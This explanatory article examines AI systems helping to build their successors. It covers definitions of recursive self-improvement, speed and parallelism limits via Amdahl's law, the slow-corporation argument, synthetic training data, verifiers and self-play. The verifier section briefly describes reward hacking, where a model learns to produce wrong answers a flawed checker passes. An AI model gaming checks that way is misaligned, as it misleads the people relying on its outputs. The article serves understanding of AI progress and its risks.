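# Using fast AI agents and simulations to improve AI systems: the feedback loop and its limits

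## What is the feedback loop, and what are its steps?

AI companies use AI systems to build AI systems. A model finished a few months ago writes much of the software for the next model (its successor), produces part of the successor's training data and helps to test it. If the successor does this work better than the old model did, the model after that should arrive sooner or be better. This process, in which progress in AI contributes to further progress, is called the feedback loop, or the loop.

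The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI systems, published a *Technical primer* on 30 November 2026 that describes how people and AI agents divide the work of AI research. AI agents, which are models that pursue a task over many steps with tools such as a code editor and a terminal, write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments. In some projects they also propose and test ideas. People still set the research priorities and judge which ideas and results deserve more work. AISI calls this growing delegation AI R&D automation. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) uses the term more broadly. *When AI Builds AI*, CSET's report on an expert workshop, applies it to any use of AI that speeds up progress in AI research and engineering.

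### How a frontier model is made

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Its core is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. The open Llama models, which the web introduction *Understanding AI* uses as an example, came in versions with 7 billion and 70 billion parameters.

Pre-training sets these numbers. Software feeds the network a huge collection of text, and at each point the network assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). If p is the probability it gave to the token that came next, the error is −log p, which is zero when p is 1 and grows as p falls. The software then adjusts all the parameters slightly to lower the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Nobody writes grammar, facts or programming skill into the network by hand. For this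 reason, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, says that researchers largely grow such systems rather than design them in the traditional sense, as Kumari (2026) reports in *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement*. Researchers can therefore seldom work out on paper whether a change to the recipe will help. They have to test it, and much of AI research consists of such tests.

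After pre-training, a model can continue text but is poor at carrying out requests. Instruction tuning corrects this by training the model on many examples of tasks and good responses. Reinforcement learning then lets it learn by trial and error in a training environment, consisting of a task, some tools and a scoring rule. For example, the model might try hundreds of repairs to a faulty program. A verifier, in this case a set of automatic tests, determines which repairs work, and the training software makes the steps that led to them more likely. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* compares these environments to video games that the model can play very fast, and says that the program AlphaZero mastered chess in four hours of this kind of training. Unlike chess, much of the work that people want from AI has no exact rules or undisputed result.

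The next step is evaluation, in which staff and automatic tests measure what the model can do and look for dangerous abilities or bad behaviour. The company then deploys the model, often internally first. CSET notes that companies frequently use new models for their own AI research before releasing them to the public. A company can therefore use a model to improve its AI systems before anyone outside has seen that model.

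All of this runs on specialised chips, and people in the field call computing power "compute". Training compute builds a model. Inference compute runs the finished model, whether for a customer or for an agent doing research. Experiment compute runs the trials, usually on smaller models, that test whether an idea works. Since the same chips can often do all three jobs, a company that runs more agents may have fewer chips left to test the agents' ideas.

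### Five steps, and what each may wait for

One turn of the loop involves five kinds of work, which overlap in practice. Each large turn also contains many small ones, such as improving a data filter or speeding up a training program.

1. Make data and training environments: AI systems can write practice problems, keep the ones whose answers a program can check and build environments around them, but they may wait for knowledge that nobody has recorded, or for fields where only an expert or a real-world trial can tell a good answer from a bad one.
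2. Propose and code experiments: agents can suggest changes to the training recipe and write the software that tries them out, though they may wait for a person to decide which question is worth the chips.
3. Run the experiments: agents can start the runs, fix crashes and tabulate results at any hour of the night, and what they wait for is experiment compute and the running time of the experiments themselves.
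4. Train the successor: agents can tune the training software and repair faults as they occur, but the main run ties up a great many chips for a long time, and extra labour does little to shorten it once it has begun.
5. Test and deploy the successor: AI systems can write test questions, grade answers and probe for weaknesses, yet they may wait for people to interpret ambiguous results, for evidence from actual use and for someone with the authority to approve a release.

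The loop began with coding and running experiments because much of that work is painstaking and repetitive. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* gives the examples of adjusting the settings of a training run, running thousands of tests and comparing the outputs of models. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* treats much of AI research as reducible to software engineering, where agents are strongest. Coders may soon not need to write any code, according to Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?*, but an AI system that can negotiate for a collection of scientific papers nobody has yet digitised may be some way off.

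The waiting matters because a turn of the loop cannot be shorter than its slowest essential step. If a turn takes ten months, three of them spent on the main training run, and AI does everything else ten times as fast, the other seven months shrink to about three weeks. The turn then takes 3.7 months, so the loop is only 2.7 times as fast. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, treat training time and the compute needed to find better algorithms as possible brakes on a runaway loop. In a letter to the British prime minister, also dated 30 November, AISI's leadership named scarce compute, a shortage of new training data and the inability of AI systems to interpret ambiguous results on their own as things that could slow progress, according to Inc. Russia.

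### Three claims that are easy to confuse

People often conflate three claims about the loop: that AI helps with AI research, that it helps more with each generation of models, and that this growth sustains itself without more people or compute. Evidence for one claim can be poor evidence for another.

Few people dispute that AI helps researchers build AI systems. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, points out in Mint's *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* that researchers have for years used one generation of models to write code for the systems that produce the next. This alone is unremarkable, since engineers have long used computers to design computers. CSET reports that some observers regard AI in research as a mundane extension of existing software tools.

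AI's help with research grows only if each generation of AI gets better at the skills that research requires. A model that gives better medical advice than its predecessor but is no better at research is no more help in building the next model. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of ways in which AI could cause catastrophe, points out that a rising share of work done by AI does not by itself demonstrate a sustained process of improvement; the share also rises when a company hands over more of its easy tasks. A change in the pace of progress is better evidence. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, reported such a change at Anthropic in November 2026. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and AI's own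 contribution probably explained most of the increase.

Even that leaves open whether the growth sustains itself. In an invented example, a laboratory takes ten months to produce a successor with the current model's help. The next three successors, each an equal step forward, take nine, seven and five months, but the laboratory also doubles its chips with every generation. To tell whether the growth sustains itself, one would need to know how long those three successors would have taken with the old staff and the old chips. If the answer is eleven, thirteen and sixteen months, the models may well be giving more help each time, but the problems are getting harder faster than the help is growing, and the added chips mask the slowdown. If the intervals would still have shrunk, the loop is accelerating even without more staff or chips, which people call an intelligence explosion.

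Informed people disagree widely about how much the loop will accelerate AI progress. The futurist Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, accepts that AI is already helping to improve itself, but estimates that the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. In a July 2026 note, researchers at METR consider several reasons an acceleration might fizzle out. Data, experiments, training compute or inference compute could run short, or the gains could stay confined to abilities that do not carry over. They find none of these reasons overwhelming and say they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. Participants in CSET's workshop did not agree on whether progress is more likely to speed up or level off. They also recognized that new data might not settle the disagreement, because the two camps start from different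 assumptions about how AI research works.

### Good's argument

The strongest and oldest of the three claims comes from the British mathematician I. J. Good. In 1965 he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human being in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones again, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make". Discussions of self-improving AI still quote this phrase, for instance *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017).

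Good's argument establishes that a machine better than people at everything would also be better at designing machines. But an intelligence explosion requires a further premise about the pace of improvement, which Good did not supply. If each improvement is twice as hard to find as the one before, and each new machine is only one and a half times as good at finding improvements, then every step takes a third longer than the last, and the machines keep improving but more and more slowly. Good also started from a machine that is better than people at everything, whereas the present loop started with systems that are not, so for now it still depends on people at several points.

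The argument doesn't require a single program that rewrites its own code, although later writers took up that idea. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) traces its history. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2001, 2007) developed the idea of a "seed AI" and reserved the term recursive self-improvement (RSI) for changes that increase a system's capacity to improve, not those that only make it better at some task. The strictest version is Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine (2007), an agent that may rewrite any part of itself once it has proved that the change is beneficial. Companies that train frontier models have no such proofs and rely on experiments and tests, which can mislead.

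### What counts as recursive self-improvement

In its loosest common meaning, RSI is AI systems improving the process that produces AI systems. People disagree about how much human work it may include and how fast it must go. According to METR's note of July 2026, everyone agrees that RSI involves feedback from models' abilities to their improvement. Some, including the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk, apply the term to any such feedback. Others want the feedback to be strong enough for super-exponential growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the last (for example, a year, then nine months, then six). Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic reserve the term for fully autonomous growth. The METR researchers gave up on RSI as a technical term and ask instead whether the feedback is strong enough for "self-sustaining acceleration".

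AISI's primer uses RSI strictly, to mean the full automation of AI research and development, to the point where "no human intervention is needed". The RAND Corporation paper *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) uses the term much more loosely, for AI systems that contribute to their own improvement. It also reports that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. Whether RSI has begun therefore depends partly on the definition, since it began years ago under the looser definition but nobody has yet shown it under AISI's.

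Autonomy and acceleration are different things, so these definitions can't be ranked from weakest to strongest. A loop with no people in it could still run slowly if chips were scarce, while a loop in which people choose the research questions could speed up sharply if agents did everything else. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* uses "autonomous RSI" for cases where AI systems do much of the work of generating, evaluating and carrying out successive improvements with limited human direction, and says that anyone using the term should specify how much human involvement remains and where. AISI does not treat full automation as the point at which concern should start. As AI systems do a larger share of the work, each generation shapes the next more, and a faster pace could outrun the ability to measure capabilities and assess risks well before the loop is fully automated.

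A group of 35 Chinese researchers, from ByteDance, Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and elsewhere, prefer a scale to a threshold. Their preprint *The Last AI Built by Humans* appeared on 10 September 2026 and, as Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* notes, has not gone through peer review. The Rundown AI's *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors* (2026) sets out its five levels:

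- Level 1: the AI carries out upgrades that people designed.
- Level 2: it diagnoses its own weak spots and decides how to fix them.
- Level 3: it decides what to learn next.
- Level 4: it decides how to adapt after deployment.
- Level 5: it can redesign the improvement process itself.

CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve* explains that an improvement qualifies for the scale only if it lasts beyond a single task and passes to successor systems, so a chatbot correcting one of its answers does not qualify.

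The researchers sorted 491 existing papers by level, putting 75.4% at Levels 1 and 2 and 5.9%, about 29 papers, at Level 5. A paper's level reflects what kind of control its method gives the AI. It does not measure speed or show sustained gains across successive generations of models, which remain an open problem. Even at Level 5, people may set the objectives, protect the evaluations, grant access to resources and veto a release, so a system could reach the top of the Chinese scale and still fall short of RSI as AISI defines it. The researchers expect systems to move up the levels most easily in coding, where tests immediately show whether a change works, and less easily in robotics, science and medicine, where feedback is slower and costs more.

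## How much is gained by running agents fast and in large numbers?

An AI agent could speed up research even if it were no smarter than the person whose work it takes over. One copy may be faster than that person at steps that must be done in order, an advantage in serial speed. A company can also run many copies in parallel, around the clock.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a "speed superintelligence" as a system that can do everything a human mind can do, only much faster. A mind running ten thousand times as fast as a human brain could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. To such a mind, physical events would seem to happen in slow motion, so Bostrom expected it to prefer working with digital objects. AI research is mostly digital, but a training run still takes as long as the chips need, so a three-month run would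 feel like twelve and a half years to a researcher who thinks 50 times as fast as a person.

### Serving speeds and prices

A language model writes its output one token at a time, so the most direct measure of an agent's speed is output tokens per second. Large models in standard service write roughly 50 to 80 tokens per second. *OpenAI sidesteps Nvidia with unusually fast coding model on plate-sized chips* (Edwards, 2026) gives 68.2 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and *DeepSeek V4 Pro gets refreshed* gives 78.1 for that model's August 2026 version.

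Companies charge more for faster service. Anthropic's *Fast mode* runs the same model at up to 2.5 times its standard output speed. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* announced a service that runs GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras chips at up to 750 tokens per second. OpenAI gives this as up to 14 times the standard speed, which would put the standard service at about 54 tokens per second. Cerebras's own comparison, *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast with OpenAI* (Er, 2026), puts Ultrafast at 11 times the speed of Anthropic's Fable 5 and 5 times that of Opus 4.8 in fast mode. These figures come from the sellers, and Diario TI's *OpenAI prueba Ultrafast para ejecutar GPT 5.6 Sol* (2026) notes that OpenAI gave maximum speeds without showing how many requests reach them.

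The price of speed has fallen quickly. When Anthropic introduced fast mode in February 2026, it charged $150 per million output tokens on Opus 4.6, six times the normal price (Willison, 2026). By November it charged $40 on Opus 5.5 and $80 on Fable 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Fast mode* guide for its coding tool, Claude Code. At $40, an agent that wrote 200 tokens per second all day would cost about $690 a day in output alone. OpenAI gave no price when it previewed Ultrafast.

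### Why tokens per second are not a multiple of human speed

Comparing the speed of agents and people requires an estimate of how many tokens a day of human research is worth. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) bases its estimate on a benchmark of AI research tasks, on which models wrote an average of 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. At 54 tokens per second, the standard service would write that many in about 2.6 hours, making it 3 times as fast as a person working an eight-hour day. Ultrafast, at 750 tokens per second, would take 11 minutes, making it 43 times as fast. But Chan and colleagues allow for an error of about a factor of ten in either direction. If a day of research takes 5 million tokens, the standard service is about three times slower than a person, and Ultrafast is only about four times faster.

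Even a good estimate of this kind would cover only the time the model spends writing. Anthropic's faster service shortens that time but not the wait before the first token, and Diario TI adds that an application also spends time processing its input, calling tools and communicating with outside systems. Suppose an agent waits 5 seconds for the model to begin, writes 500 tokens of code and then spends a minute running tests. At 54 tokens per second, the step takes about 74 seconds. At 750 tokens per second, the model writes about 14 times as fast, but the step still takes about 66 seconds, making the agent about 1.13 times as fast overall.

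The gain is much larger when the work is mostly reading and writing. OpenAI uses Ultrafast internally to search, query data and synthesize information. It says research teams that might normally start experiments overnight and check the results in the morning could complete several iterations in a working day (Help Net Security, *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol runs up to 14× faster with Ultrafast mode*, 2026). This is OpenAI's description of its own product, and it includes no measurements. Anthropic recommends standard mode for long tasks that an agent carries out alone, since speed matters less there. Much research work consists of such tasks, though speed matters again if the next experiment can't start until the agent has finished.

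### Amdahl's law

Computer engineers have a rule for this. In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out that the parts of a calculation that processors cannot share limit what extra processors can achieve. The rule applies to any job of which only a part gets faster. If p is the share of the original time that the faster part took up, and s is how many times faster that part becomes, the whole job speeds up by

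S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

A project with 10 hours of thinking and coding and 40 hours of waiting for training runs has a p of 0.2. Agents that think and code 30 times as fast cut the 10 hours to 20 minutes, so the project takes 40.3 hours instead of 50, which is 1.24 times as fast. If the project instead has 40 hours of thinking and coding and 10 of waiting, it takes 11.3 hours, which is 4.4 times as fast. Making the agents another ten times as fast would add almost nothing in the first case, because even infinitely fast agents would speed up the project only 1.25 times, compared with 5 times in the second case.

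Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, applies the law to science in general. If AI does 40% of the work 90 times as fast, the whole gets done only about 1.65 times as fast. He notes that this calculation is simplistic because the bottlenecks may themselves change, which matters a good deal for AI research. A laboratory with cheap, fast agents would run its projects differently. In the project with 40 hours of waiting, the agents might do three times as much planning and so need only half as many runs. The planning would take a human 30 hours but the agents one, and the waiting would fall to 20 hours. The project would then take 21 hours, and the speedup would rise from 1.24 to 2.4 times. How far planning can replace experiments depends on whether labour can substitute for computing power.

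Agents can also start on other projects while they wait. Amdahl's law gives the time until one result arrives, but a laboratory running five projects at once may get five results in that time if it has enough chips for all of them. This helps little if the second project depends on the outcome of the first.

Working without breaks removes another delay, the time a finished experiment waits for somebody to look at it. Suppose each experiment takes six hours and the next one depends on its result. A researcher who works from nine to five can start one at nine and another at three, but the second finishes at nine in the evening and its result waits until the next working day. That makes ten experiments in a five-day week. An agent that thinks no faster than the researcher, but works all seven days and starts each experiment as soon as the last one finishes, completes 28. If each experiment took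 three months, losing an evening would hardly matter.

### Why a thousand copies do less than a thousand times the work

Companies already run agents in large groups. Chan and colleagues note that one OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation in 2026 involved roughly 1,200 agents. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicts that the effective workforces of the leading laboratories will grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands within a year or two, and that agents will make up the vast majority.

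Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate on the order of 10 trillion tokens a day. If one researcher's daily work takes 500,000 tokens, that would equal the work of 20 million researchers, with a range of 2 million to 200 million. The estimate assumes AI systems that match human experts and cost no more to run than today's. It also counts all of the company's capacity for running models, including the part that serves customers.

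Twenty million researchers would make progress less than 5,000 times as fast as 4,000 do. Doubling the workers and machines in a car factory gives about twice as many cars, because the second half can do the same work as the first. In research, making the same discovery twice adds almost nothing. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, bases his argument on this difference. Extra researchers speed up progress only as far as someone can divide the research into different useful tasks that can be done at the same time, and then combine the results.

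Researchers start duplicating each other's work early, even when they have no habits in common. If 100 agents each pick one of 100 equally promising ideas at random, they will cover about 63 of them. Another 100 agents will add only about 23 more. Copies of one model do worse than random choice because they tend to pick the same ideas. Trammell thinks Einstein and Bohr together may have advanced quantum mechanics faster than a hundred copies of Einstein would have. He expects that developers could eventually make a group of agents more varied than a human team, but today such groups are much less varied.

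Coordination reduces duplication, but sharing everything with every agent can be harmful. *AReaL-RSI* (2026) describes a system in which a leader agent guides a team of research agents, and tests it on tasks that include speeding up kernels, the small programs that carry out a chip's basic calculations. On seven combinations of task and model, agents that shared their experience and had specialised roles produced kernels with running times 1.9% to 27.5% shorter than those from agents that explored independently. The running times were 1.3% to 33.9% shorter than those from agents that shared their experience but had no roles. Because 33.9% is larger than 27.5%, sharing alone must have done worse than no sharing in at least one case. This fits the paper's warning that indiscriminate sharing can lead a group to settle too early on one approach.

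Some steps also depend on earlier results, so extra agents cannot do them in advance. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) divides science into routine work, which agents can share, and a chain of insights in which each builds on the last. If the insights make up 10% of the labour, Amdahl's law limits the speedup to about 10 times. The 10% is an assumption, and the limit applies only while insights arrive at their present pace. Adding agents does not raise that pace, but an agent that could produce the insights faster than people do would raise it. When the steps are mental work, running agents faster therefore helps more than running more of them.

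Economists often summarize these losses with a single exponent, λ (lambda), so that N researchers working at once make progress at a rate proportional to N^λ. When λ is below 1, the losses are known as the "stepping-on-toes effect", a standard term that Ord (2026) uses in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) sets λ at ¾, which means a thousand times as many researchers make progress about 178 times as fast. If λ were 0.4, they would make progress about 16 times as fast.

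Nobody knows the right value for AI research. Chan and colleagues average existing estimates from three subfields and get 1.40, which would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress. This figure is uncertain because the estimates measure research labour by counting people who have published papers, and they come from years when computing power was also growing fast. Some of the progress they attribute to researchers may have come from that growth in computing power.

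A fixed exponent may be the wrong description, because any λ above zero implies that enough researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast. Trammell offers a robot factory as a counterexample. No number of today's engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they need several rounds of finding, making and testing improvements. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also considers a λ that falls as the workforce grows. Researchers would take on the easily divided tasks first, until newcomers could do little useful but wait for experiments. Better tools could increase the number of researchers who can usefully work at once. Trammell thinks that switching from human to machine researchers could bring a large one-time jump in that number, because agents can share code and experiment logs without years of training.

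### The slow-corporation argument

The effect of slower researchers on the pace of research may be easier to estimate than the effect of faster ones. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (Greenblatt and Lifland, 2025) uses this idea in a thought experiment about three companies with different staff but the same total amount of computing, measured in years of use of one Nvidia H100 chip.

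| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to work | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | median of a frontier AI company | similar to today's frontier companies | level of the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total chip-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

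NormalCorp resembles a leading AI company of the near future. AutomatedCorp is the same company after it has handed all its research to agents that work 50 times as fast as people, including a factor of 3 for working around the clock.

Greenblatt, the main author, guesses that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to match SlowCorp's total progress. He argues that if going from SlowCorp to NormalCorp multiplies progress by ten, going from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp should multiply it by at least roughly as much, and his best guess is 20. Anyone who thinks that slower staff would severely hold back a company but faster staff would barely help it has to explain why the present speed is so special. Chan and colleagues argue similarly that AI progress would probably slow dramatically if there were a tenth as many researchers today, or if they worked at a tenth of the speed.

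Most of the gain in this argument comes from speed. To account for the losses from parallel work, Greenblatt and Lifland count the 50-fold growth in staff as only about a threefold gain (an exponent of 0.3). They also suppose that about ten chips can run either one researcher at 50 times human speed or, ignoring efficiency losses, 50 researchers at human speed. With an exponent of 0.4, the 50 slower researchers would get only about five times as much done as one of them working alone. A company with a fixed number of chips would then get more from the single fast researcher, as long as the work consists of thinking.

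But Amdahl's law explains why slowing researchers down can lengthen a project far more than speeding them up shortens it. In the project with 10 hours of thinking and 40 of waiting, staff who are 50 times slower need 500 hours for the thinking, so the project takes 540 hours instead of 50, almost eleven times as long. Staff who are 50 times faster need only 12 minutes, but the project still takes 40.2 hours, a gain of 1.24 times. This happens whenever waiting already takes up most of the time and extra thinking can't replace it, even if there is nothing special about the present speed.

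Greenblatt and Lifland discuss a version of this objection using wheat farming as an analogy. A farm with a hundredth of its usual water would lose most of its crop, but a hundred times the usual water on the same land would add little. They doubt that this matters much for AI, because the computing power available for research has grown more than ten-million-fold since AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network, and progress never seemed to depend on keeping staff and chips in a precise balance. One reader replies that research may instead be limited by the number of experiments close to the size of the largest models, and that this number did not grow in the same way.

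Another reader objects that part of SlowCorp's loss comes from the suddenness of the change. Current AI research methods suit the current ratio of people to chips, but SlowCorp has 625,000 chips for every researcher and little idea how to use them. A company that had always had few, slow researchers would have automated more of its routine searches years ago and arranged its training runs to finish in a day. It would still be slower than NormalCorp, but by less than the thought experiment suggests. AutomatedCorp's gain has no counterpart to the loss from sudden change, so the tenfold starting figure is probably too high.

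The thought experiment is most convincing as a reply to people who are sure that faster researchers would make no difference. Greenblatt and Lifland imagine aliens who think 50 times more slowly than people and who could use the same reasoning to dismiss the benefits of human speed. But the aliens could also check how much of their time they spend thinking and how much they spend waiting, and an AI company can do the same. Greenblatt and Lifland accept that experiments which vary the amount of research labour could give an answer where intuition does not. To test the effect of numbers, Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and finding the point at which additional agents mostly repeat each other's work.

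## Can AI systems make the training data for their successors?

Synthetic training data are produced by an AI system rather than written by a person or recorded by a device. The leading AI companies already train on such data. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure under the EU's AI Act, lists GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 among the models that generated training data for Astra, the company's flagship model of September 2026. OpenAI also uses more specialised models to fill gaps in subjects, languages and formats where data are scarce. Anthropic trained Mythos 5 and Fable 5, two versions of one model, partly on "synthetic data generated by other models".

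Outsiders can't tell how much of the training these data account for. OpenAI does not disclose the share. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists synthetic text but does not list the models that wrote it, according to *Claude Opus 5*, an assessment by the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin. The lab graded 38 training data summaries in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) and found that vague language about synthetic data was a common problem.

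Synthetic data strengthens the feedback loop only if a better model makes better data than its predecessor did, which is more true of some methods than others.

### Rewriting existing text

The simplest method is to have a language model rewrite text that people wrote. For example, the model might turn a web page into a tutorial, and developers then add the result to the training data. The new version contains roughly the same facts, but in a form that may be easier to learn from. The method appeals to companies because they have already collected most of the web text that their software can reach.

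Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained more than 1,000 models of up to 3 billion parameters on different mixtures of web pages and synthetic text. Rephrased pages alone were no better than the originals. But when the amount of data was large, a mixture of one third rephrased and two thirds original text reached the same error 5 to 10 times as fast as the original text alone. Textbook-style text invented by a model did notably worse than web pages when used on its own. The web pages were unfiltered. Rephrasing improves some of the badly written pages that a good filter would remove, so a company that already filters its data carefully should expect a smaller gain.

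*How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026), a later study from the AI company Hugging Face, used a tougher comparison. The researchers generated over a trillion tokens of rewritten text. For each style of rewriting, they trained a new 1.2-billion-parameter model on equal parts rewritten and original text, and averaged its scores on 12 tests. A model trained on DCLM, a carefully filtered collection of web pages, scored 13.77. Paraphrasing pages in the style of Wikipedia gave a slightly lower score of 13.14. Turning them into mathematical word problems with worked solutions gave 15.31, and turning them into tables with a question and answer gave 14.83. Restating the information therefore did little, while reorganising it into problems and answers helped.

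The size of the rewriting model hardly mattered. With the word-problem format, a generator with 270 million parameters led to a score of 13.80, one with 1 billion to 15.31, and one with 27 billion to 14.76. The exact order means little, because some scores rise and fall by more than a point as the generator grows. Still, Kang and colleagues also found no reliable benefit from generators above about 8 billion parameters, and *BeyondWeb* (2025) reports that the quality of a rewriting model does not predict the quality of its data.

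If this holds for frontier models, rewriting would improve training once, but using a better model to rewrite would bring no further gain, so rewriting would add little to the feedback loop. However, the evidence comes from models far smaller than those at the frontier. In the Hugging Face study, one instruction, which asked the generator to plan before rewriting, did work better with a generator of 4 billion parameters than with one of 1 billion. More demanding kinds of rewriting may therefore continue to benefit from better models.

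### Keeping only the solutions that pass a check

A model can also generate training data by attempting each problem many times. A verifier discards the failed attempts, and the model or its successor trains on the rest. Zelikman and colleagues (2022) used this method in *STaR*, where a language model wrote out its reasoning, trained on the reasoning that led to correct answers, and repeated the process.

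The Chinese company DeepSeek used it on a larger scale to make its R1 model, released in January 2025. DeepSeek first trained a model by reinforcement learning and had it produce several answers to each problem. It kept the correct ones, which came to about 600,000 worked solutions, and added about 200,000 other examples, such as writing and factual questions. It then trained a fresh copy of its base model (a model that has been through pre-training only) on all of these roughly 800,000 examples, and later used the same examples to train several smaller models.

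A model can produce correct training solutions even for problems it usually gets wrong, if it makes many attempts and a verifier picks out the correct ones. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of being right, the chance that 64 attempts all fail is 0.95⁶⁴, or about 4%. With a perfect verifier, 64 attempts per problem would therefore yield a correct solution to about 96% of such problems.

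Real verifiers make mistakes, and even rare mistakes matter when most attempts are wrong. Suppose the verifier accepts every correct answer but also passes 2% of the wrong ones. Of 1,000 answers, 50 are correct and 950 are wrong. The verifier accepts the 50 and also 19 of the wrong ones, so only 50 of the 69 accepted answers, or 72%, are correct. In general, if p is the share of attempts that are correct and f is the share of wrong answers that the verifier passes, the correct share of the accepted answers is

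p / (p + (1 − p)f).

The same verifier gives much worse data on harder problems.

| Attempts that are correct | Problems solved at least once in 64 attempts | Accepted answers that are correct if the verifier passes 2% of wrong ones | The same if it passes 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | nearly 100% | 96% | 99.8% |
| 5% | 96% | 72% | 98% |
| 1% | 47% | 34% | 91% |
| 0.1% | 6% | 5% | 50% |

This method can get stronger with each generation. If a model's success rate on the hardest problems rises from one attempt in a thousand to one in a hundred, the share it solves over repeated attempts rises from 6% to 47%, and those solutions can train the next model. But the verifier is least accurate on the newly solved problems, so verifiers have to become more accurate as the problems get harder.

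How accurate a verifier can be depends on the subject. A program that checks formal mathematical proofs passes almost no wrong ones. Automatic software tests miss some errors, since a repair can pass every test and still fail on a case they don't cover. Often no program can check a legal memo or a research plan, so companies use people or another AI model instead. Two verifiers that each pass 2% of wrong answers would together pass only 0.04% if their mistakes were independent, but two copies of one model are likely to miss the same things. A verifier that consistently misses one kind of error does more damage than one that errs at random, because training then teaches the model to produce wrong answers of that kind, a problem known as reward hacking.

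AI models now do part of this supervision for frontier models. Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that, according to OpenAI, other models played a significant role in supervising Astra's training, a first for the company. Supervision could mean grading answers, watching the training run for faults, or both, and the brief statement doesn't specify which. If it includes grading, the accuracy of OpenAI's older models now affects what its newer ones learn.

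### Self-play

Someone still has to supply the problems that the model attempts. In self-play, the system that is learning supplies them too.

The best-known example is AlphaZero, which Google's AI laboratory DeepMind introduced in 2017. It was given the rules of chess but no human games, and it began by playing random moves against itself. Before each move, the program searched through possible continuations, using a neural network to estimate which moves were promising and who was likely to win. The search usually found a better move than the network first suggested. The training software then adjusted the network to predict both the move the search had chosen and the result of the game. The improved network made later searches better, so the program gradually played stronger games.

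AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess against itself in nine hours, using about 5,000 of Google's specialised chips to generate the games. This was a small but complete feedback loop that ran without human involvement once started. It was possible because the rules of chess determine the winner exactly, and checking the result takes almost no computation. Playing an opponent of equal strength also kept the task at the right difficulty. Even under these ideal conditions, AlphaZero's playing strength rose steeply at first and then levelled off.

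Mathematics and programming have no opponent, so something else has to set problems of suitable difficulty. *Absolute Zero* (2025) gives both jobs to one language model. In the proposing phase, the model sees a few earlier problems and writes a new one, which consists of a short program and an input. A computer runs the program to check that it works, that it does nothing unsafe and that it gives the same output every time. If it passes, the problem joins a growing collection. The model then attempts three kinds of task based on such programs:

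- Deduction: given the program and the input, predict the output.
- Abduction: given the program and the output, find an input that produces it.
- Induction: given examples of inputs and outputs with a short description, write the program.

Running the code again shows whether the answer is correct. The proposer gets no reward for a problem that the solver always or never gets right. For other problems, its reward is larger the less often the solver succeeds, which pushes it towards problems that are hard but possible. On average, the resulting models did better on coding and mathematics tests than comparable models trained on tens of thousands of problems selected by people.

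The "zero" in the name applies only to this stage of training, because the model had already learned to program from human code during pre-training. Running a program also confirms only that a problem has a definite answer, without testing whether solving it teaches the model anything useful.

Self-play works less well without an exact verifier. *R-Zero* (Huang et al., 2025) also had a language model set its own mathematics problems, but it treated the solver's most frequent answer to each problem as correct and trained the solver on it. As the problems became harder over three rounds, the share of these answers that were correct fell from 79% to 63%, though the solver still improved.

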